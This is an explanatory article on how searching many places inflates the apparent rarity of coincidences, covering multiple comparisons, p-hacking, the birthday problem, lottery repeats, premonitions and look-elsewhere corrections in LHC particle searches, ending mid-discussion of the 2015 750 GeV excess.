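# P-hacking and the look-elsewhere effect in beliefs built on coincidences: paranormal and conspiracy claims

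## Coincidence, chance and selection: the basic ideas

A coincidence is a striking match between events or facts with no known causal link between them. Many paranormal and conspiracy beliefs rest on coincidences, such as a dream that resembles the next day's news, or numbers taken from the Great Pyramid that match a well-known constant. People who hold these beliefs often defend them by calculating the probability of one particular match, arriving at something like one in a million, and concluding that chance cannot explain it. The figure may be correct, but it is usually the wrong one to use, because nobody had singled out that match beforehand and many others would have seemed just as remarkable. The relevant probability is that of finding some equally striking coincidence anywhere people might have looked, which is often quite high.

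The look-elsewhere effect is the rise in the chance of finding a striking result that comes from searching in many places. It can be large even in a small search. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 1,000 events that fall at random over a year. The chance that eight or more fall on one particular day, say 14 March, is less than 1%, but the chance that eight or more fall on at least one of the 365 days is over 93%. Someone who scans the calendar, finds a crowded day and quotes the 1% figure has ignored the other 364 days. Physicists call the figure for the single day a local p-value and the figure for the whole year a global one.

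Green and colleagues wrote for the Royal Statistical Society about doctors and nurses who fall under suspicion because many of their patients have died. The stakes are higher than with dreams or pyramids, but the reasoning is much the same, since people often notice the cluster of deaths before they calculate its probability.

### Probability and evidence

In 1989 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller defined a coincidence as a set of surprising events that people perceive as meaningfully related but that have no apparent causal connection. MathWorld's *Coincidence* repeats this definition. Two dinner guests who discover that they share a birthday meet it, but two whose telephone numbers both contain a 7 do not, because nobody finds that meaningful. Coincidences are therefore hard to count, since what qualifies depends partly on the observer.

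A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen, if only chance were at work. Ten tosses of a fair coin give nine or more heads about 1.1% of the time, so a result of nine heads has a p-value of about 0.011. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

A p-value describes the data on the assumption that some explanation is true, not the explanation itself. The American Statistical Association therefore warned against reading it as the probability that chance produced the result (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). Green and colleagues illustrated the mistake with animals: nearly every dog has four legs, but a four-legged animal is probably not a dog. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Green and colleagues also pointed out that the usual calculation assumes only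 one test was done, an assumption that rarely holds for coincidences.

Getting from the data to the explanation takes more information, and a medical test shows what kind. The base rate is how often an event happens in the relevant population anyway: if 1 person in 1,000 has a certain disease, the base rate is 0.1%. The prior odds are how probable one hypothesis is relative to another before the new evidence: for a random member of that population, the odds are 999 to 1 against having the disease. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another: if 90% of ill people and 1% of healthy people test positive, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90 in favour of illness. Bayes' rule combines these quantities:

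posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds, which are the odds after taking the evidence into account, are 1/999 × 90, or about 0.09. That is about 11 to 1 against the disease, so a patient with a positive result on a fairly good test is still probably healthy. Among a million such people, 900 of the 1,000 who are ill test positive, but so do 9,990 of the 999,000 who are well.

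The rule matters for extraordinary claims because their prior odds are usually low. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that a given medical professional is a serial killer at around one in millions. Chance might therefore remain the better explanation even for a cluster of deaths that is a million times more probable under murder than under chance. Someone who puts the odds against telepathy at a million to one needs a likelihood ratio of a million to reach even odds. People can reasonably disagree about prior odds. Selection distorts the likelihood ratio, because it changes how probable the evidence was under chance.

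### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose that a match has probability p of turning up on any one try, and that there are N independent tries, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Each try misses with probability 1 − p. All N tries miss with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. In every other case there is at least one hit, so:

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

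If a researcher runs 20 independent tests on pure noise, each with a 0.05 chance of a false positive, the chance that none comes out "significant" is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one "significant" result is therefore about 64%.

For small p there is a shortcut. Multiplying out (1 − p)^N gives 1 − Np, plus terms in p² and higher powers. As long as Np is well below 1 those terms hardly matter, and the chance of at least one hit is roughly Np. The shortcut fails once Np gets near 1. In the case of the twenty tests Np is exactly 1, which is the average number of false hits and not the probability of getting one. For a match with odds of one in a million, the figures run as follows:

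| Number of tries, N | Np | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

Real tries are rarely fully independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one hit is lower than the formula gives. Whether or not the tries are independent, that chance is never greater than Np.

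The tries can be spread across many people. Green and colleagues mentioned a California couple who won two lotteries on the same day, which one estimate put at odds of 26 trillion to one. Hardly anyone took this as proof of a fix, perhaps because everyone knows how many people play. When a run of deaths occurs around one nurse, people focus on that nurse and overlook all the others. If such a run has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening to any one professional, and there are 50 million professionals, the formula gives a 99.3% chance that it happens to at least one of them.

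Suppose we learn only that at least one of twenty tries succeeded, where each had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. Chance alone produces that outcome 64% of the time. A rival hypothesis can give it a probability of at most 1, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Someone who presents the successful try as if it were the only one could make the ratio seem as high as 1/0.05, or 20.

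For coincidences, N is the number of opportunities, meaning the different matches people would have found equally striking if they had occurred. This number is less precisely defined than a number of tests, and statisticians have several names for the ways it grows.

### Four names for related errors

*Multiple comparisons* is the simplest of them. Someone makes many comparisons, each with a chance of a false hit, and the formula above applies directly. Cicero remarked in 44 BC that anyone who shoots at a mark all day will sometimes hit it, and that people who dream every night should not be surprised if some dreams come true. When N is known, it is easy to correct for. A researcher with twenty tests can require a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, for each, which brings the chance of any false hit back to about 5%.

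*P-hacking* means trying several analyses or data selections and reporting only those that give a low p-value. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2013), in *P-Curve*, used the word for reporting only the analyses that "work". If a report shows one test out of twenty, readers cannot correct for the other nineteen because they do not know about them. Wasserstein and Lazar considered p-values reported this way essentially uninterpretable.

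*Forking paths* are the choices of analysis that researchers would have made differently if the data had been different, even if they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, give the example of a study by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely than other women to wear red or pink. A difference for red alone or pink alone would also have suited the theory. The researchers could also choose which days to count as fertile. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all the others, while another team, in a similar study published in the same journal and year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest.

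Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, which followed from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accepted this but did not think it solved the problem. One scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and researchers who settle the details after seeing the data are using the data to choose among them, even if they run only one analysis. The analyses they would have run on other data matter because a p-value measures how often chance would have produced a result at least this extreme, and nobody can work that out without knowing what those analyses would have been. Preregistration, which means recording the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data, removes this uncertainty.

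The *Texas sharpshooter fallacy* is drawing the target around the shots after firing them. John Venn, a Cambridge logician, told a version without a Texan in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). A man showed some spectators a small chalk target on a door, with a bullet hole through its centre, and told them he had fired the shot from an old fowling-piece at a hundred yards. He had, but he had aimed only at the barn door in general and chalked the target around the hole afterwards. Venn used the story to illustrate the error of choosing the class an event belongs to after it has happened, judging from that class how rare the event is, and then feeling as surprised as if one had been waiting for it all along. The earliest version with a Texan that Decision Science News found dates from 1977, when Seymour Grufferman applied it to leukaemia clusters whose boundaries in time and space investigators had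 drawn to fit the cases.

In *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers distinguished the sharpshooter from Cicero's archer. The archer needs a great many arrows to hit a fixed target, while the sharpshooter needs only one bullet because he draws the target afterwards. Saying that a coincidence was the first thing anyone looked at is therefore no defence of it, because the odds of finding one rise with the number of targets that someone could have drawn.

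Venn also described a case in which the target came first. He imagined hiding a banknote in one book in a large library and leaving the room. A stranger then comes in, walks straight to that book and takes it away. If the library holds 10,000 books, a random choice lands on the right one once in 10,000 times, while a thief who knows about the money picks it almost every time, so the likelihood ratio is close to 10,000. Selection has not inflated this ratio, because the book with the banknote was already the target before the stranger arrived. Venn doubted that anyone could find good enough statistics to put a number on such a case, but he thought it legitimate to ask how many people who take books in this way really take them at random.

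None of these errors requires dishonesty. Venn's marksman misled his audience on purpose, but Venn believed that people often do the same thing unconsciously. Gelman and Loken came to regret the spread of words like "p-hacking" and "fishing", which suggest a researcher hunting for a result. *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog about the food researcher Brian Wansink, argues that such words make honest scientists who make the mistake look like cheats, and lead scientists who know they are not cheating to assume that their work is sound. Similarly, someone who finds a coincidence in the digits of a date may have done a single calculation, got it right and reported it faithfully, and still have badly overstated the evidence.

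### Searches that nobody recorded

Wasserstein and Lazar held that valid conclusions from p-values require knowing at least how many analyses the researchers ran, which ones, and how they chose what to report. In a laboratory, that information often exists or can be reconstructed. A questionnaire has a fixed number of items and a data file a fixed number of columns, so a critic can count the comparisons they allow.

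Everyday coincidences leave no such record. A woman thinks of an old friend, and then he phones. She has no log of the times she thought of someone and nothing happened, or of the calls from people she hadn't been thinking of. A careful diary would include those, but it would still omit events that would have impressed her just as much but never happened, such as a letter from the friend, an encounter with a stranger who shared his name, or news of his death. It would also omit everyone else who thought of a friend that day and experienced no coincidence.

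The argument can depend entirely on the missing number of opportunities. If the odds against her call were a million to one, the chance of at least one such call in ten independent opportunities would be about one in 100,000, which is still remarkable. With a million independent opportunities, at least one such call would be more likely than not. A sceptic who says that something of the kind was bound to happen is also making a claim about the number of opportunities, and should support it with an estimate rather than pick a convenient number because no record exists.

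## How many striking coincidences chance produces

The opportunities for a shared birthday can be counted exactly. In a group of 23 people, the chance that at least two have the same birthday is 50.7%, if all 365 days are equally likely. Most people guess that an even chance takes a much larger group, perhaps because they imagine someone matching their own birthday. Each person has only 22 others to match, which gives a chance of about 6%. But a match between any two people counts, and 23 people make 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs.

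Each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of matching. If we treat the 253 pairs as independent tries, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (364/365)^253, or 50.05%, very close to the exact figure. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of people, so the chance climbs quickly. Sixty people make 1,770 pairs and have a 99.4% chance of a shared birthday. Real groups seem to fit the calculation fairly closely. According to WhyDoMath, six of the ten English Premier League football matches on 19 April 1997 had a shared birthday among the 23 people on the field, counting the referee.

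### Looser matches and more kinds of match

Diaconis and Mosteller (1989), in *Methods for studying coincidences*, gave approximations that extend the birthday problem to other coincidences. With n people and c equally likely categories there are about n²/2 pairs, each with a 1/c chance of matching, so the chance of no match at all is about e^(−n²/2c). That falls to one half when n is about 1.2√c. Two variations cover near misses and several kinds of match at once:

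| What counts as a match | People needed for an even chance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same category out of c | 1.2√c | Same birthday: 23 people |
| Two dates within k days of each other | 1.2√(c/(2k+1)) | Birthdays at most a day apart: 14 people |
| Any one of several kinds, with c₁, c₂, … categories | 1.2/√(1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + …) | Kinds with 365, 500 and 1,000 categories: 16 people |

Under the second rule, 2k+1 days match each person's birthday instead of one. The approximation is slightly off for very small groups. For birthdays within a week of each other, it gives six people, while an exact calculation gives seven. *Persi Diaconis on coincidence* (2013) summarises a lecture in which Diaconis used seven.

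The third rule adds together the chances of the different kinds of match. Kjellerstrand tested it in *Coincidences II in Picat* on 10,000 simulated groups of 16 people, and 49.96% of them contained at least one match. With 33 people, the figure was 95.7%. The birthday problem needs 23 people for a roughly even chance of a match. Here 16 are enough only because two more kinds of match count, not because the people are more alike.

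### Matching on several traits at once

People are usually more impressed by several matches between the same two people. In *A Double Birthday Paradox in the Study of Coincidences* (2024), the mathematician Marco Pollanen imagines two strangers on a long train journey who find that they were both born on 29 February, that they have the same surname, and that their mothers share a maiden name and a birthday. Multiplying the separate odds gives about 1 in 1.1 trillion, but Pollanen points out that this calculation ignores all the other facts the strangers might have compared without finding a match.

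His model shows how much those other facts matter. In a school of 1,000 pupils, any two have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching on a given trait, such as the last three digits of a phone number. The chance that two named pupils match on four named traits is one in a trillion. But the school contains 499,500 pairs of pupils, so the chance that some pair matches on those four traits is about one in two million.

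Now suppose that someone checks more than four traits and accepts a match on any four. Ten traits contain 210 different sets of four, and 100 traits contain 3,921,225. The expected number of matching pairs is roughly the number of pairs, times the number of sets of four, times one in a trillion. With small corrections for pupils who match on more than one set, it grows like this:

| Traits checked | Sets of four | Expected matching pairs | Chance of at least one |
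|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.0000005 | 1 in 2 million |
| 10 | 210 | 0.0001 | 1 in 9,600 |
| 20 | 4,845 | 0.0024 | 0.24% |
| 50 | 230,300 | 0.11 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3,921,225 | 1.8 | 84% |

Pollanen calls this a double birthday paradox, because the opportunities multiply with both the number of people and the number of traits. His simulations showed the same steep rise. Traits are independent in the model, which makes it conservative in one respect, because two people from the same small town are more likely than strangers to share several traits at once, such as a surname, a school and a family doctor.

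He also gives an example that might fool a researcher and resembles a search through a DNA database. Suppose any two records in a file of a million have a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching. Exactly one matching pair turns up about 30% of the time. A single match looks more meaningful than several would, because several might make the researcher suspect the method.

### Someone, somewhere

The general principle, which Diaconis and Mosteller named the law of truly large numbers, is that even a very improbable event will probably happen somewhere if the sample is big enough. If a coincidence has a one in a million chance of happening to each person each day, a country of 250 million people should produce 250 cases a day, or about 90,000 a year.

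Their main example was a woman who had won the New Jersey lottery twice. A front-page New York Times story put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which they called "the correct answer to a not very relevant question" (passage reproduced in Singal, 2004, *Coincidences*). That figure is the chance that one particular person who buys one ticket for each of exactly two New Jersey lotteries wins both. The woman had bought more tickets than that, and a different double winner in another state would also have made the news.

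Stephen Samuels and George McCabe, statisticians at Purdue University, calculated the chance of a double lottery winner somewhere in the United States. It was better than even over seven years, and better than 1 in 30 over four months, the time between the woman's two wins. Counting anyone in the country instead of one named person, and seven years of tickets instead of two tickets, raised the probability by a factor of more than eight trillion. Much of the increase comes from the first win, because lotteries produce winners all the time. Only a second win by one of these many winners, most of whom can keep buying tickets, is unusual.

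Newspapers were still making the same mistake in 2022. When New York's Take Five lottery drew the same five numbers at midday and in the evening on 27 October, the New York Post reported odds of 1 in 331 billion. In *No Lottery Miracle* (2022), the neurologist Steven Novella traced the figure to the newspaper's experts, who had squared one ticket's 1 in 575,757 chance of winning a draw. The result is the chance that both draws produce five numbers named in advance. Whatever numbers come up at midday, the chance that the evening draw repeats them is 1 in 575,757. Over ten years of daily draws, the chance of at least one such repeat is about 1 in 158.

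Novella then loosened the criterion. An evening draw that matched the next midday's would have caused the same stir, and counting those matches doubles the chance. Any repeat within a week would probably have caused the same stir too. Two draws a day for ten years produce about 95,000 pairs of draws less than a week apart, so by that standard this one lottery has about a 15% chance of a repeat per decade.

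In September 2009, Bulgaria's lottery drew the same six numbers out of 49 in two consecutive draws. According to *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery*, a Scientific American article by the statistician David Hand, a spokeswoman said this had never happened before in the lottery's 52 years, and the sports minister ordered an investigation. Hand thought the number of lotteries in the world and the number of years they have run were enough to explain the repeat.

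A rough calculation gives him some support. At two draws a week, 52 years contain about 5,400 consecutive pairs of draws, and each pair has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of matching. The chance of a repeat is therefore about 1 in 2,600 for one lottery and about 7% for 180 such lotteries, roughly the number Novella says exist worldwide. An immediate repeat somewhere was unusual but hardly a miracle. Pollanen adds that nobody won the top prize in the first draw, but 18 tickets won it in the second. Players do not choose their numbers at random, and some may well have copied the previous winning set, which could explain what might otherwise look like evidence of fraud.

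### A miracle a month

Littlewood's law applies similar reasoning to a single life. Under this law, a normal person experiences about one miracle a month, where a miracle is an event of special significance with a probability of one in a million. The physicist Freeman Dyson set out the argument in 2004, in a review of a book on pseudoscience. He supposed that people are awake and active for about eight hours a day and see or hear something happen about once a second. That makes roughly 30,000 events a day and a million a month, of which one should be a miracle. *Littlewood's law of miracles*, in The Skeptic's Dictionary, gives a more exact figure of about 35 days for a million events.

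Dyson credited the law to the Cambridge mathematician John Littlewood. *Origin of ‘Littlewood’s Law of Miracles’*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, reports a search of Littlewood's book that didn't find the law. The closest match was a remark that, with a lifetime to choose from, odds of a million to one are "a mere trifle". The essay concludes that Dyson probably coined the law himself.

The result of Littlewood's law depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that each second brings a separate event. Someone who reads for an hour hardly has 3,600 independent chances of a coincidence, and at one event a minute, people would wait nearly six years for a miracle. The second is that a miracle is an event with odds of one in a million, a threshold Dyson set by definition rather than measured. If only events with odds of one in a hundred million astonished people, they would wait over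 nine years for one, even at one event a second.

Littlewood's law may also give too low a rate, because it counts single events and a coincidence joins two. Novella notes that if 100 things happen to someone in a week, they form 4,950 pairs, any of which might match in some way. Depending on how one counts, the same life could contain a miracle every decade or several every week. Dyson's calculation shows that ordinary life offers a great many opportunities for coincidence, but his estimate of one miracle a month depends too much on his choices to use as a prediction.

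Most of the remarkable coincidences people hear about happened to someone else. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, another essay on Branwen's website, argues that news and social media now collect oddities from eight billion people. An event with a one in a billion chance of happening to any given person in a month will happen to about eight people a month, so readers can come across such events regularly.

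### Thinking of someone just before news of a death

The same kind of counting applies to premonitions. In a 1965 letter to *Science*, the physicist Luis Alvarez described an apparent premonition of his own. Something in a newspaper reminded him of a man he had known in his youth, and a few minutes later he found the man's obituary in the same paper. Alvarez estimated that chance alone produces about 3,000 cases a year in the United States, or close to ten a day, in which someone thinks of an acquaintance in the five minutes before learning of that person's death.

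The physicists Georges Charpak and Henri Broch later made a similar estimate, which Shermer (2004) described in a magazine column. Suppose that ten people you know die each year, and that you think of each of them once a year. A year contains 105,120 five-minute intervals, so the chance that one of these thoughts falls in the interval that would make it seem like a premonition is 10/105,120, or 1 in 10,512. Among the 295 million Americans of the time, that gives 28,063 cases a year, or 77 a day.

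Ten deaths a year seems like a lot. In a newspaper article, Shermer (2004) assumed that each person knows about 150 people fairly well and that 0.8% of the population dies annually, which gives 1.2 deaths a year among a person's acquaintances. Using 1.2 instead of ten lowers the estimate to about 3,400 cases a year, or nine a day, which is close to Alvarez's result. But one thought a year is surely too few for people one knows fairly well. At one thought a month, the total rises to about 40,000 a year, and people who would be just as impressed by a gap of an hour have twelve times as many opportunities on top of that.

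These calculations also assume that thoughts and deaths are unrelated, but often they are not. People think more about relatives who are old or ill, who are also the most likely to die. A woman who worries every hour about her father in hospital will almost certainly have been thinking of him shortly before she hears that he has died.

So in a country the size of the United States, chance alone should produce at least several apparent premonitions a day, and perhaps hundreds. We should therefore expect to find one well-documented story, or a book of a few hundred, even if telepathy doesn't exist. Such stories would support telepathy only if they occurred more often than chance predicts, which is hard to show when reasonable assumptions give predictions that differ by a factor of ten or more.

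### Can the law explain anything at all?

Henry Bauer, a retired professor of chemistry and science studies with an interest in psychic research, argues in *Random Coincidence or Psi* (2019) that even a very small p-value for a striking experience cannot rule out chance, because nobody knows how many possible events the experience came from. If enough opportunities can produce any coincidence, the law of truly large numbers might always be enough to explain it.

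This is a fair criticism of how sceptics sometimes use the law. In his newspaper article, Shermer calculated that Americans remember 53.8 billion dreams a year, compared this with 2.6 million deaths, and concluded that some of the dreams would inevitably be about some of the deaths. He was very likely right, but large numbers alone are not enough to establish this. He never worked out how many matches to expect or how close a match would have to be.

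Pollanen repeats a more doubtful claim about Joan Ginther, who won four lottery prizes of between $2 million and $10 million over 18 years. The claim is that someone, somewhere in the world, was almost certain to win four major jackpots in such a period. The estimated odds of her wins were 1 in 18 septillion (18 followed by 24 zeros), which averages about two million to one per win. At those odds, someone who buys one ticket a week for 18 years has about a 1 in 550 trillion chance of winning four times. Even among a billion such players, the chance that any of them wins four times is about 1 in 550,000.

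Someone who buys twenty times as many tickets is about 160,000 times as likely to win four times. Pollanen did not know how many tickets Ginther had bought. "Almost certain" is a guess without that number and some idea of how many people buy on a similar scale.

Bauer's argument goes too far, however, because people can estimate the number of opportunities for many kinds of coincidence, and the estimate can be evidence against chance. The odds against a bridge player being dealt all thirteen spades are about 635 billion to one. McFadden, in *Unlikely Events and Coincidence*, supposes that 20 million players each receive 30 hands a week, which should produce one such hand about every 20 years. But the bridge expert Oswald Jacoby pointed out that players report perhaps a dozen a year. That is about 240 times the expected rate, so chance is a poor explanation. McFadden attributes the excess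 to practical jokers stacking the deck, which he says people have confirmed many times.

Pollanen did a similar count for six Canadian lotteries that each draw six numbers from 49. They held 12,504 draws in total between 2004 and 2023, and he found 13 sets of numbers that had come up twice, which he judged close to the 11.2 expected by chance. But his formula gives the expected number of draws that share their numbers with another draw, so it counts every repeated set twice. The 12,504 draws make about 78.2 million pairs, and dividing by the 13,983,816 possible combinations gives 5.6 expected repeats. Chance would produce 13 or more in only about one in 200 such collections of draws. The excess could still be luck, or it could come from errors in the lottery websites that supplied the results. Either way, the data fit chance less well than Pollanen thought, and readers can discover this only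 because he gave figures instead of just saying that repeats were bound to happen.

For most everyday coincidences, nobody has compared how often they happen with how often chance predicts they should. In Nautilus' *Coincidences in My Life Have Me Wondering* (2026), the science writer George Musser describes repeatedly running into the same American while backpacking through Sudan, Kenya and Malawi, then meeting him again a year later on a street corner in Honolulu. Musser finds sceptics "hand-wavy" about the odds of such things happening to a particular person. He also cites Sharon Rawlette, a philosopher sympathetic to paranormal explanations, who says sceptics take it for granted that incredible events occur at the predicted rate. Musser suggests collecting statistics, because there might be something to explain if one-in-a-billion events turned out to happen several hundred times a day.

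Such an excess would not have to be paranormal, as the bridge hands show. Musser favours the explanation that hidden common causes make some coincidences more likely than they seem. Backpackers, for example, follow the same few routes, stay in the same hostels and go where earlier travellers have made it easy to go. Musser also taught himself the melody of "Mr. Tambourine Man" one evening and saw a post about the song on the social network Bluesky the next morning. He looked up every mention of the song there in 2025 and found that they came in clusters, set off by events such as an auction of Bob Dylan's manuscript lyrics. Calculations that treat such events as independent will often underestimate how likely a coincidence is.

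Naming the match beforehand avoids the unknown number altogether, and Bauer tried this. His family had secured its escape from Nazi-ruled Austria on Friday 13 January 1939. Exactly 39 years later, on Friday 13 January 1978, a university decided to offer him a job that changed his career. He reasoned that if this was more than chance, something significant might happen to him after another 39 years, on Friday 13 January 2017, but nothing notable happened that day.

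## How physicists correct for searching in many places

Particle physicists often look for a particle without knowing its mass, so unlike Bauer, they cannot name the match beforehand. But they know which masses they have searched, so they can calculate how often chance alone would produce an equally striking result somewhere in that range.

### Looking for a bump

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, smashes protons together. Two separate teams of physicists, ATLAS and CMS, record the results with detectors of the same names. To look for an unknown particle that decays into two photons, they use the energies and directions of each pair of photons to calculate the mass of the particle that would have produced it. They then count the pairs at each mass. Most pairs come from familiar processes and form a background that is spread smoothly over a wide range of masses. A new particle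 would add pairs close to its own mass and make a bump on the smooth curve. Physicists give these masses in GeV, a unit slightly larger than the mass of a proton.

Random fluctuations in the background make bumps too. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) shows readers a plot of counts in 100 narrow intervals and asks how many peaks they can see. The data are random and contain no real peaks, but with 100 intervals there is a 63% chance that at least one has a p-value below 1%.

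For a bump at 126 GeV, the local p-value is the probability that the background alone would produce an excess at least as significant at that energy. The global p-value is the probability that it would do so anywhere in the range searched, and the trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. Physicists usually convert a p-value into sigma (σ), the number of standard deviations for which a value drawn from a bell curve has that probability of falling more than that far above the average. A p-value of 2.3% is 2σ, 0.13% is 3σ, and about 1 in 3.5 million is 5σ.

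### Counting independent places

The simplest corrections treat the range as N separate places. To keep the chance of any false alarm below α, the Bonferroni correction requires a local p-value of at most α/N. For twenty tests and an α of 0.05, that is 0.0025. The Šidák correction assumes that the tests are independent and solves 1 − (1 − p)^N = α for p, which gives nearly the same threshold, 0.00256. In an example from *Entropic taming of the Look Elsewhere Effect* (Rédei and Gömöri, 2023), a 5σ bump in one of 100 independent places has a local p-value of 3 in 10 million and a global p-value of about 3 in 100,000, a trial factor of about 100.

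Choosing N is harder. The physicist Tommaso Dorigo, in an article for CMS, suggested dividing the width of the range by the width of the bump. The number of masses tested is a poor choice because neighbouring masses share most of the same data. In *Combined results of searches for the standard model Higgs boson* (2012), CMS tested 183 masses and found a smallest local p-value of 0.001. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the two to give a global p-value of 18%, but CMS's own estimate was 1.5σ, or about 7%. Testing twice as many masses in the same range would have doubled the Bonferroni figure without adding anywhere new for a bump to appear.

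### Simulating the whole search

With simulation, physicists don't have to choose N. They generate artificial data sets that contain only background, scan each one exactly as they scanned the real data, and record its most significant bump. The global p-value is the fraction of artificial data sets whose most significant bump is at least as significant as the real one. Any dependence between neighbouring masses affects the simulated scans just as it affects the real scan, so physicists don't have to calculate it separately.

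But this method takes a lot of computing. Establishing a 5σ global result requires around ten million simulations, according to *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010). Only about three of them would contain a bump that large.

### Gross and Vitells's method

Gross and Vitells found a way to manage with a small number of simulations, or sometimes none. Imagine a graph of the local significance at each mass, which makes a wavy line. Choose a low threshold Z₀, such as 1σ, and let N₀ be the average number of times the line crosses it going upwards when there is only background. If the highest point on the real graph has a local significance of Z, then in the simplest case:

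global p-value ≤ local p-value + N₀ × e^(−(Z² − Z₀²)/2)

The two terms correspond to the two ways a line can get above Z. It can start above Z at the left edge of the range, with a probability equal to the local p-value, or it can cross Z on the way up further along. The probability of at least one upward crossing is never greater than the average number of upward crossings, just as the chance of at least one hit is never greater than Np. For high values of Z, the probability and the average are almost equal, because a second crossing is very unlikely when even one is rare.

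Crossings at 5σ are too rare to count directly, so physicists count crossings at a low threshold, where there are plenty, and use the formula to calculate how many to expect at a high one. The formula relies on earlier results by the statistician R. B. Davies, which show that the average number of crossings falls in proportion to e^(−Z²/2) as the threshold Z rises, provided there are enough data for the usual bell-curve approximations to hold. The range and the resolution of the detector affect how many crossings there are, but not how quickly the number falls.

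ATLAS and CMS give an example in their joint guidelines, *Procedure for the LHC Higgs boson search combination in Summer 2011* (2011). The largest bump has a local significance of 3σ, or a p-value of 0.00135, and the plotted significance crosses 1σ upwards eight times. The correction term is therefore 8 × e^(−(9 − 1)/2), or 0.147. Adding the local p-value gives 0.148, so chance alone would produce a bump this significant in about 15% of such searches. The correction reduces the result from 3σ to about 1σ and raises the p-value by a trial factor of about 110.

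The same eight crossings give larger trial factors for more significant bumps:

| Local significance | Local p-value | Global p-value | Trial factor | Global significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.00135 | 0.148 | 110 | 1.0σ |
| 4σ | 0.000032 | 0.0045 | 141 | 2.6σ |
| 5σ | 0.00000029 | 0.000049 | 172 | 3.9σ |

The trial factor grows with the range because twice the range contains about twice as many crossings, which nearly doubles the global p-value. The trial factor also grows with significance. With only background, the local p-value is also the average fraction of the range in which the line lies above the threshold. At high thresholds, the width of each peak above the threshold shrinks roughly as 1/Z. Each unit of length above a higher threshold therefore contains more separate peaks, any of which could have been the reported bump.

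Gross and Vitells express both effects in an approximate formula, in which R is the effective number of independent regions in the range:

trial factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × R × Z

Their simulated search had about 5.6 regions, which gives a trial factor of 22 at 3σ and 36 at 5σ, so counting regions alone would have given too small a correction. They estimated the number of crossings from 100 simulations, then checked the method against about a million more. The results agreed closely for large bumps.

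The method also works reasonably well with very little information. *Look-elsewhere effect* (2023), an online tutorial, applies it to a 2.45σ bump in artificial data. Counting five crossings in that one data set gave a global significance of 0.66σ, with an uncertainty of 0.35σ, close to the 0.73σ found from 10,000 simulations.

### The Higgs boson

The Higgs boson was the last particle in the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, that nobody had observed. The theory predicted how a Higgs boson of any given mass would decay, but not what its mass was. In early 2012, ATLAS reported an excess near 126 GeV in *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson* (2012), and CMS reported one near 124 GeV. That July, the two teams announced a discovery in *Observation of a new particle* (2012) and *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012). Each gave global figures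 for a wider and a narrower range:

| Result | Local significance | Global, wider range | Global, narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, February 2012 | 3.5σ | 2.2σ (110–600 GeV) | 2.5σ (114–146 GeV) |
| CMS, February 2012 | 3.1σ | 1.5σ (110–600 GeV) | 2.1σ (110–145 GeV) |
| ATLAS, July 2012 | 5.9σ | 5.1σ (110–600 GeV) | 5.3σ (110–150 GeV) |
| CMS, July 2012 | 5.0σ | 4.5σ (110–145 GeV) | 4.6σ (115–130 GeV) |

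The significance did not rise steadily. *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012) reported that when ATLAS finished analysing its 2011 data, the local significance fell to 2.9σ and the global p-value rose to about 15%. At that p-value, about one in seven searches of data containing only background would produce an excess at least as significant somewhere in the range searched.

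The 2012 collisions confirmed the 2011 excess. On their own, they gave ATLAS an excess of 4.9σ at 126.5 GeV and CMS one of 3.8σ at about 125 GeV. These figures needed little correction because the physicists already knew from the 2011 data where to look.

The ATLAS results also fit the prediction that trial factors grow with significance. Over the full range, the trial factor was about 60 for the 3.5σ excess and about 100 for the 5.9σ one, almost exactly in proportion to their significance. The close agreement is partly luck, since the 2.9σ result had a trial factor of about 80. ATLAS noted that the factor also depends on the mass resolution of the combined searches.

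### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, the ATLAS and CMS teams both reported more photon pairs than expected near 750 GeV, where the Standard Model has no particle. According to *Effective interpretations of a diphoton excess* (2015), the excess was 3.6σ locally and 2.0σ globally at ATLAS, and 2.6σ locally and 1.2σ globally at CMS.

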